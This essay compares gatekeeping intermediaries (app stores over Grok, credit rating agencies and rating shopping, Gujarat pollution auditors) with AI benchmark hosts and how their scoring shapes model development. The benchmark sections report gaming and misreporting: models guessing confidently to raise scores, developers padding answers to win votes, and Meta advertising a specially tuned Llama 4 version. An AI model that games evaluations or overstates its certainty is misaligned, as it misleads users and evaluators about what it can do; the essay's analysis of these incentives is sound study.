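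Grok was still in both stores in December, according to Sherman. By then, Virginia and Oregon had sued SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, over sexualised images made with Grok. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that some in the technology press suspected Apple had written its October rules partly with Grok in mind.

### Do the stores treat everyone alike?

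*Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, contrasts the stores' inaction over Grok with how quickly they removed apps that let people report immigration enforcement. The senators considered those apps lawful, and the stores removed them after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* mentions an older suspicion, which critics had raised about Meta's apps, that the stores are lenient with rich companies that have many users.

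Treating Grok differently from a nudify app is defensible. A nudify app has little other use, so removing it has almost no effect on honest users. Removing Grok would have taken a general chatbot away from everyone who used it properly, and Apple could impose a milder penalty by refusing updates. ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026), which tracks changes to the rules, describes a similar sequence in which Apple asks a developer to remove forbidden content and submit an improvement plan, and may then suspend the app until it complies.

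But Apple kept Grok in its store while the app was out of compliance and people were using it to make fake nudes on a far larger scale than most small apps could. Apple also had a legal reason to be cautious about removing it. In August 2025, Musk had said he planned to sue Apple for leaving X and Grok out of its recommended apps (Fortune, *Musk says he’s suing Apple for not featuring X and Grok*, 2025). Removing a rival AI company's app would have strengthened his complaint.

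App stores seem more willing to remove apps made by small developers, who can do little about it, than those made by large companies. This matters for AI safety because a few large companies own the most capable models, and those companies' mistakes could do the most harm. A threat to remove a leading chatbot restrains its developer only if the developer believes the store would carry it out.

### How much a developer loses without the stores

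Even a store that carried out its threats would have limited power over an AI developer. Apple tells developers in its guidelines that if their apps don't fit the store, "there is always the open Internet". A chatbot works well in a web browser because the model runs on remote servers and the phone only has to send and display messages.

This bypass reduces the coverage of an admission rule. As an invented example, suppose that half of a chatbot's customers come through app stores, and that 60% of them would switch to its website if the app disappeared. The stores can then withhold only 20% of the market. In the earlier example, an admission rule needed 30% coverage when a developer lost little by cutting corners, so this one would fail. ATT isn't a good guide to what stores can do about AI, because no website could give an app the identifier that the operating system had withheld.

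Competition rules now let developers distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store, through rival marketplaces or their own websites in the European Union and through rival marketplaces in Japan. Apple still checks these apps, but against fewer rules. In the guidelines as they stood in April 2026, the bans on pornography and the moderation requirements for user-generated content applied only to Apple's own store. But the October revision blocked apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation from the alternative routes too. According to ConductAtlas, by June Apple had replaced the guidelines' references to the EU and Japan with "some markets and certain platforms", which suggests that it expects such routes to spread.

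Removal from the app stores would still hurt a developer that depends on consumers, since many people look for new apps there and pay through the stores. It would have little effect on a developer that sells mainly to businesses, because those customers connect their own software directly to the developer's models and no app store handles the sale.

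## Credit rating agencies, an intermediary that joined the race

Losing one app's commission would hardly affect Apple, but credit rating agencies have more to lose by being strict, because most of their income comes from the borrowers whose debt they grade. A borrower who dislikes one agency's standards may be able to go to a more lenient one. All the agencies value a reputation for accuracy, but each can win fees by relaxing its standards a little, so they can end up in their own race to the bottom.

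### Why borrowers need ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and how much lenders would recover if it didn't. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA, the safest grade, down to D, for debt in default. Moody's, the third large agency, has a similar scale. Debt rated BBB− or better is "investment grade", and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that ratings let investors judge the broad risk of tens of thousands of securities without studying each one. A better rating also lowers the interest a borrower pays.

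Regulation made ratings hard to do without. In the 1930s, US authorities began using them to regulate the bonds that banks held. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, created an official category for agencies whose ratings it recognised. Many pension funds and money market funds can buy only investment-grade debt, and insurers must hold more capital against debt with a lower rating. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, point out that ratings could therefore greatly affect demand even if they contained no information about risk.

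A rating works as an admission rule for investors bound by these rules, and only as a label for investors who are free to ignore it. Borrowers who want money from the bound investors have little chance of bypassing the rating requirement. Coverage was also very high, since three agencies had more than 90% of the market in 2008. Rating agencies were therefore harder to bypass and covered more of their market than app stores do, which put them in a better position on those two counts to restrain risky borrowing than app stores are in to restrain AI developers.

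Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. This worked only if subscribers didn't share the ratings, and sharing became harder to prevent when cheap photocopying spread in the early 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers, the borrowers whose debt it rates, in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). Under this issuer-pays arrangement, anyone can read the ratings for free. In early 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed on most deals, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could earn it $212,500.

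### How standards slip

The issuer-pays model is most dangerous for structured debt, which banks design with a particular rating in mind. To create a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the income in slices called tranches. Holders of the senior tranche are paid first, so their claims can be much safer than the average asset in the pool. The bank wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because investors accept lower interest rates on AAA debt and more of them are allowed to buy it.

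Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable rating before they asked for one. The prospectus typically made certain ratings a condition of the sale. If an agency wouldn't grant them, the bank could change the deal, or pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. Asking several agencies for a rating and using only the most favourable is called rating shopping. In 2008 Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged that there was a lot of it.

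An agency that refused to relax its standards risked losing the fee to a rival, and each agency that relaxed them put more pressure on the others to do the same. Many investors, and the rules governing what they could buy, continued to treat every AAA rating as equally safe.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, built a model of these incentives. An issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it, and nobody pays for a bad one. An agency that privately thinks a security is bad therefore earns nothing by saying so. If it calls the security good, it collects the fee, but investors will discover the lie if the security defaults, and will ignore the agency's ratings from then on. The agency inflates the rating when

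*f* > *k* × *R*

where *f* is the fee, *k* is the chance of being caught and *R* is the future profit that the agency would lose along with its reputation.

Suppose the fee is $0.5 million and the agency's reputation is worth $10 million. When the agency thinks a security is bad, it is right 80% of the time, and a bad security has a 10% chance of default. If the agency inflates the rating, it has an 8% chance of being caught, which costs it $0.8 million on average. That is more than the fee, so the agency tells the truth. The table shows how easily this result can change.

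| Situation | Fee | Chance of being caught | Reputation at stake | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $0.5m | 8% | $10m | $0.8m | Honest |
| Boom that halves the default rate | $0.5m | 4% | $10m | $0.4m | Inflated |
| Competition that halves future profits | $0.5m | 8% | $5m | $0.4m | Inflated |
| Large issuer that pays twice the fee | $1m | 8% | $10m | $0.8m | Inflated |

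Bolton and colleagues also distinguish sophisticated investors, who understand the agency's incentives, from trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. Trusting investors may be fund managers whose pay depends little on how their investments turn out. The more of them there are, the more an issuer gains from a good rating and the more an agency can charge for one. The model therefore predicts that ratings are most inflated in booms, when trust is high and defaults are rare.

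Competition probably reduces the future profits an agency stands to lose by lying, as in the table, which makes lying more tempting. But it also makes lying less tempting by reducing the fee, because a second good rating adds less to the price of a security than the first.

Shopping for ratings does damage even if no agency lies. An honest agency that is right 80% of the time will mistakenly approve 20% of bad securities. If an issuer can try two such agencies that make their mistakes independently, 36% of bad securities will get at least one good rating, and with three agencies, 49% will. Investors see the good rating and may never learn about the others. This is why, in the model, two honest agencies serve the market worse than one. Two honest agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings, so the model doesn't imply that a monopoly is always preferable.

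Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, long before the ratings of structured debt collapsed. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) attributed the delay to the growing complexity of the assets. Agencies nearly always agree about a simple bond, so its issuer gains little by seeking a second rating. If each agency were right 99% of the time, a second opinion would raise a bad security's chance of approval only from 1% to 2%. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, so the most favourable of several ratings is too favourable on average, even if each agency's forecasts are unbiased.

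### When S&P changed who paid

The four years between Moody's switch and S&P's provide a natural experiment. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

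A change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why the gap closed. S&P might have moved closer to Moody's for some other reason unrelated to fees, but that wouldn't easily explain why its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the borrower was weaker.

Going back to investor-pays might not solve the problem. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, found that S&P inflated its ratings of subprime mortgage debt even where it had no issuer-pays incentive to do so. Investors who already own a bond, like its issuer, don't want it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean towards their clients' positions.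 The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were better able to scrutinise the rating.

### When Fitch became a serious competitor

Politicians and regulators had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by examining how ratings from S&P and Moody's changed as Fitch's share of ratings rose. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others.

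They found that ratings rose with competition. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step better than it would otherwise have had. The estimate fell to one in nine, with weaker statistical support, after they controlled for lasting differences between firms and changes in each firm's finances. Ratings also predicted the interest rates investors demanded less accurately.

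The clearest decline was in how well ratings predicted defaults, which could be tested only for S&P. Firms with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with investment-grade ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Rating shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all public corporate bonds in the US whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn thought it more likely that competition had reduced the future profits from a good reputation, the *R* in the model. They also considered whether Fitch had expanded where defaults were harder to predict, but ordinary accounting ratios predicted defaults no worse in those industries. This suggests that the ratings had deteriorated rather than that the firms had become more opaque.

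Other researchers disagree. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's expansion with different controls for hidden differences between industries, and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. An earlier study by Covitz and Harrison, which Becker and Milbourn describe as strong evidence, found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002. Most of that period came before Fitch reached its full size, so Covitz and Harrison's finding and Becker and Milbourn's could both be right, because concern for reputation may restrain two agencies facing little competition better than three competing hard for business.

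*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share. Competition evidently doesn't always lower standards, and its effect depends on which agency is competing and how much pressure regulators apply.

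### Structured debt before the crash

Concern for their reputation restrained agencies less when they rated structured debt. The products were new, so there were few past defaults to check ratings against. The business was also exceptionally lucrative, and Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. An agency that expects such a boom to end can gain more from current fees than it risks losing in future business.

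Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs rated by one of the leading agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share that its own model would have rated AAA. The agency's share was often larger, and CDOs with larger upward adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades.

In Griffin and Tang (2009), an earlier version of the paper, the additions averaged about 12 percentage points, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. In the fifth of CDOs that did worst on the model, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the fifth that did best, the model already allowed 85.3%, and the agency added almost nothing. The adjustments therefore made very different deals look more alike, even though ratings are meant to help distinguish them.

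The agency also seems to have relaxed the standard itself. Only 1.4% of the tranches it rated AAA before April 2007 met its published limit on default risk for AAA debt, while more than 90% met only the limit for AA. If the agency had followed both its model and its standards, these tranches would have been rated BBB on average and been worth about 20% less.

We can't tell from these numbers why the analysts made the adjustments. They may have had good reasons that the model didn't capture, but none of the several that Griffin and Tang tested, including the manager's experience and insurance against losses, explained the pattern. The SEC went through more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The lack of written evidence of a plan to please issuers is only mildly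 reassuring, because an agency can gradually become lenient through many small judgments that each seem defensible to the person making them.

*The Credit Rating Crisis* reports more than 2,000 downgrades of structured debt in November 2007 alone. Downgrades continued on a large scale in 2008, and more than 11,000 of them affected securities that had been rated AAA. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that their issuers had shopped for the only favourable rating they could find.

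For CDOs, however, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which is hard to explain by shopping alone. Each agency also tended to adjust its results upward when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. They call this catering, and it resembles the loudness war more closely than shopping does, because each competitor moves towards what its rival is already doing. It also means that a second rating offers little protection when both agencies are competing for the same customer.

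### Private credit

Similar worries have returned with private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies. US life insurers have bought large amounts of it, often with unpublished ratings from smaller agencies. In October 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that commercial incentives could lead such agencies to inflate their ratings. The following month Colm Kelleher, chairman of the Swiss bank UBS, said insurers were shopping for ratings and compared this to what had happened with subprime debt before 2007.

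The incentives are worse than for ordinary bonds, though neither warning proves that the ratings are wrong. Outsiders have more trouble comparing a private rating with what later happens to the loan, so an agency that inflates one is less likely to be caught. The buyer may also welcome an inflated rating, because an insurer needs less capital to back a loan with a higher rating. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", and here both sides of the deal can gain from an inflated rating. Policyholders are most at risk, and they have no part in choosing the agency.

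Making investors pay for ratings would do nothing about this, since the insurer is the investor. US insurance regulators chose to check the ratings themselves. Under a procedure that took effect in January 2026, analysts at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners can challenge a rating used to set an insurer's capital requirement if it seems too generous.

### Paying and choosing the judge differently

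One remedy, based on Bolton and colleagues' model, is to have the issuer pay before the agency begins its analysis. The agency then earns the same fee whatever it concludes, so it gains nothing by inflating the rating. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement along these lines with the three large agencies in 2008. Issuers could still shop for ratings, because they could arrange for an agency not to publish a bad one. To stop that, agencies would have to disclose every rating that an issuer requests.

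Paying in advance also gives an agency less reason to do careful work, because its fee is assured. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators oversee the agencies' methods as well. Regulators could also make agencies publish their track records, or legislators could make agencies liable for faulty ratings. In the model's terms, these measures increase what an agency loses if it is caught.

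A more radical option is to stop issuers from choosing which agency rates their products. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign an agency to each new structured product. The final version of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, instead told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted an assignment system. The proposal would have ended most ratings shopping, but agencies with guaranteed work might not have bothered to be accurate.

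An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some evidence on that question. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, just as borrowers choose and pay rating agencies, and AI developers choose and pay some of the evaluators who test their models.

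Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the cost of the work. Plants in the comparison group paid about 24,000 on average, which was often too little to pay for real measurements.
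- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. According to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually were. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the comparison group falsely showed compliance.

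The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that hired them. The old system had therefore led auditors who were capable of honest work to file false reports, and the regulator didn't need to find better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced most of the parts together. But the pollution levels reported by auditors jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. The parts probably also depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, or accept a bribe from the plant. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a permanent system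 the engineers who check the auditors might become corrupt too.

The plants also polluted less under the reform. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, almost entirely because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in that group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

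Yet the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits gave the dirtiest plants a good reason to clean up, but plants slightly over the limit had little to fear even if an audit caught them.

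## Benchmark hosts and how models are scored

A benchmark host has an easier job than a rating agency or a pollution auditor. It can test most AI models as soon as they go on sale, without asking the developer, and it gets results within days, while a rating agency waits years to see whether a borrower defaults. But according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), developers in effect optimise for benchmark scores throughout a model's development, even when choosing its data and design. A host's scoring formula therefore influences what developers build, whether or not the host intends it to.

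### Subtracting length from the votes

The best-known leaderboard, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena), ranks models by popular vote. According to Contrary Research, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and ignores any vote cast afterward.

Hiding the models' names stops people from voting for a brand, but they can still favour long answers with headings and bullet points. A developer can therefore win votes by making its model's answers wordier.

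LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group then running the site subtracted this advantage. The usual method gives each model a strength, *β*, and assumes that the gap between two models' strengths determines how often one beats the other. LMSYS added a term for style:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = (*βᵢ* − *βⱼ*) + *γ* × (style of *i* − style of *j*)

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, so 0 means an even contest. The coefficient *γ* measures how strongly voters reward a given style. For length, LMSYS divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but hardly at all between 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescales this ratio into standard units.

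A computer finds the strengths and coefficients that best fit all the votes. It can separate strength from style because a model's answers vary in length, so the longer answer doesn't always come from the same model. The adjusted leaderboard ranks models by *β* alone.

LMSYS estimated *γ* at 0.249 for length. Suppose model A is stronger than model B by 0.1, but B's answer is one standard unit longer. The log-odds that A wins is 0.1 − 0.249, or −0.149, so A gets 46% of the votes instead of the 52.5% it would get if the answers were equally long. B's extra length is equivalent to about 43 Elo points. Formatting mattered much less. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS controlled for length, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

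Controlling for both length and formatting dropped GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

Four months earlier, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly corrected a leaderboard with an AI judge. AlpacaEval sends each model 805 requests, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. Dubois and colleagues told several models to be as concise or as detailed as possible, and found that this instruction alone could greatly change a score. To correct for this, they estimate the effect of length and predict what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

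| Model | Uncorrected win rate, concise | Uncorrected win rate, detailed | Corrected win rate, concise | Corrected win rate, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The correction worked well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 still gained about 12 points when asked for more detail. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since asking for detail can make an answer better as well as longer.

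The correction raised the ranking's correlation with Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker support than it looks, because Arena had not yet introduced its own style control and the improvement narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Better evidence is that the models that fell furthest were open ones whose developers had trained them on human preferences. This fits the suspicion that some developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

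A developer could also raise its model's score by cutting short the answers that the model was getting wrong, because the formula would then attribute the losses to brevity. Dubois and colleagues made this harder by limiting how much the formula can attribute to length.

Adjusting scores for answer length is harder to do fairly than adjusting songs for loudness. Turning a song down doesn't change the song, but an answer may be long because the model worked through its reasoning, which can also make it more accurate. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis couldn't separate length from quality and hoped to run randomised trials.

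LMArena later added a control for sentiment after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. Developers may have made their models warmer to win votes, or the warmth may have come from other changes in training. Either way, LMArena could correct for it only after models had acquired it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for style.

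In February 2026, Arena released its ranking code, so outsiders can check the calculation. The same month, it launched Max, a service that uses the votes to send each request to the most suitable model. By May, Arena was offering Max as the default in direct chat. Winning votes can now bring a developer users as well as prestige, so developers have more reason to exploit any bias that remains in the votes.

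### Scoring that rewards guessing

Many tests with right answers reward a different bad habit, guessing, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits its uncertainty.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue that benchmarks that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty are a major reason why models still hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state plausible falsehoods. When the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

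Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns it an average of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

and saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Multiplying the average by (1 − *t*) leaves *p* − *t*, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
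|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test would leave the reward for guessing in place everywhere else, which is the coverage problem again. Suppose that nine of ten tests have no penalty for wrong answers and the tenth deducts three points for each. If a developer trains its model to behave the same way on all ten, guessing raises the average score whenever the model is more than 23% sure. On the tenth test alone, guessing would raise the score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

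The *Nature* paper, a later version of the same work, has an experiment on how the usual scoring discourages a simple fix. Four leading models answered 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers then had each model answer twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and decline to answer if they didn't. The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Right minus wrong, before and after |
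|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 43, 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 5, 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 2, 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 7, 14 |

The fix removed about a third of Claude's errors and two-thirds of the other models', yet all four would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the fix raised every model's score. Without the fix, all four models were overconfident even with the rule stated. They scored below zero when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

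### Have models stopped guessing?

Some hosts now penalise errors. The most prominent is Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many benchmarks. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero, so a model should expect to gain from answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Scores run from −100 to 100.

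At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 39% of the questions right. Of the questions they didn't get right, GPT-5 answered 81% wrongly and Grok 4 64%, a percentage Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate. GPT-5's higher rate put it about 10 points behind Grok 4.

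Artificial Analysis then did roughly what Kalai and colleagues had asked. It dropped MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test that doesn't penalize errors, from its main Intelligence Index and added AA-Omniscience, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

Developers' models have changed since then, but not all in the same direction:

| Developer | Earlier model | Hallucination rate | Later model | Hallucination rate |
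|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 64% | Grok 4.20 | 17% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | Claude Opus 5 | 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 63.6% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.6% |

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives the figure for Gemini 3 Pro, and its *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives those for the Opus models. Artificial Analysis published the later Grok result in 2026. Gemini 4's figure comes from a newer version of the test, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The two Google figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but the change in questions could hardly explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

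Google and xAI made the kind of change that the benchmark rewards, but they also had customers who dislike false answers, so the benchmark may not have caused the change. Developers don't seem to have improved their scores by training on the published questions, since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows almost identical results on public and private questions.

A one-point penalty for wrong answers can fail to discourage guessing, because the more a model knows, the fewer points it can lose by guessing at the rest. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 knew more than Fable 5 but also guessed more, and the two effects cancelled out. Its successor, Fable 5.2, leads the newer version of the test with 79% right and a score of 67. So it must get about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

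The main index treats guessing differently. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%, as separate components. Although accuracy has twice the weight, this scoring can be very strict on guessing, because the hallucination rate is calculated only over questions that a model didn't get right. If, for every hundred questions on the test, Fable 5.2 correctly answered one that it now declines, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 60%, and the two components together would add slightly less to the index. A developer tuning its model to this formula could therefore gain by having it decline a question it would answer correctly.

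### When a safeguard costs points

Hosts also have to decide how to score a refusal. If Anthropic's filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5 as unsafe, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index, mostly science questions, and Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in the score. Vals AI, another host, published one set of scores with these answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It also reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

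A biologist choosing a model needs to know about those refusals. But if a host counts them as failures, a developer can raise its score by loosening its safeguards, and the people who might be harmed have no say in the ranking. Publishing both sets of scores at least lets buyers see how much of the difference comes from the safeguards.

### Private tests and unequal data

Developers can also take advantage of how a host runs its tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model on Arena and withdraw any scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. This is much like rating shopping, except that the company returns to the same host with different versions of its product.

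Repeated testing raises the top score even if all 27 versions are equally good, because some will score higher by luck. On average, the highest scorer would land about two standard errors above its true strength. If each score had a standard error of 10 points, that would be a gain of about 20 points from luck alone.

Large developers also received far more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Another 83 models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%, or less than 0.4% each on average. Developers can use the data to learn what voters ask and which answers they like. In the researchers' experiments, even a limited amount of extra data improved results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests. Such a large gain on one kind of request suggests that a model can learn voters'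 tastes without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

Arena disputed the findings. It said that its testing was open to all developers, that it published scores only for models that developers went on to release, and that ArenaHard was a separate, fixed test whose results didn't carry over to the live leaderboard. Publishing scores only for released models addresses the problem of luck, as long as those scores come from new votes. But a company can still learn from putting 27 versions in front of voters. LMArena has itself counted more than 300 pre-release tests.

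Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how misleading a score could be under these rules. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. But the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis and was different from the version people could download. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it tightened its own policies. The public version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

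Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena ban the withdrawal of scores and limit the number of private tests. This resembles the proposal to make rating agencies disclose every rating an issuer requests, but it would be easier to enforce because one host already holds all the results.

### Who pays the hosts

Arena began as a university research project and is now a company with a conflict of interest much like that of a credit rating agency paid by the issuers it rates. Sacra's *Arena as Default LLM Measurement Layer* describes it as a "$100M/year" business that sells evaluations to the labs whose models it ranks. Its early investors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also owns stakes in AI developers.

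Other hosts also have ties to AI developers. In 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which runs a rival leaderboard. Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5.1 with Anthropic before the model's release, then announced that it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role only after OpenAI had announced an impressive score on the benchmark.

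None of this shows that a host has changed a result to please a customer. Doing so would also be harder than inflating a bond rating, because anyone can rerun a public test on a released model and get a similar result within days, and Arena's voters don't know which model produced each answer. Bias could more easily enter through decisions that outsiders can't check or that have no obviously right answer, such as which tests to include in an index, how to count refusals, and how many private trials to allow.

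### Safety scorecards

A host could reward safety directly by scoring it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), new safety benchmarks have expanded, but the infrastructure for responsible AI isn't keeping pace with deployment.

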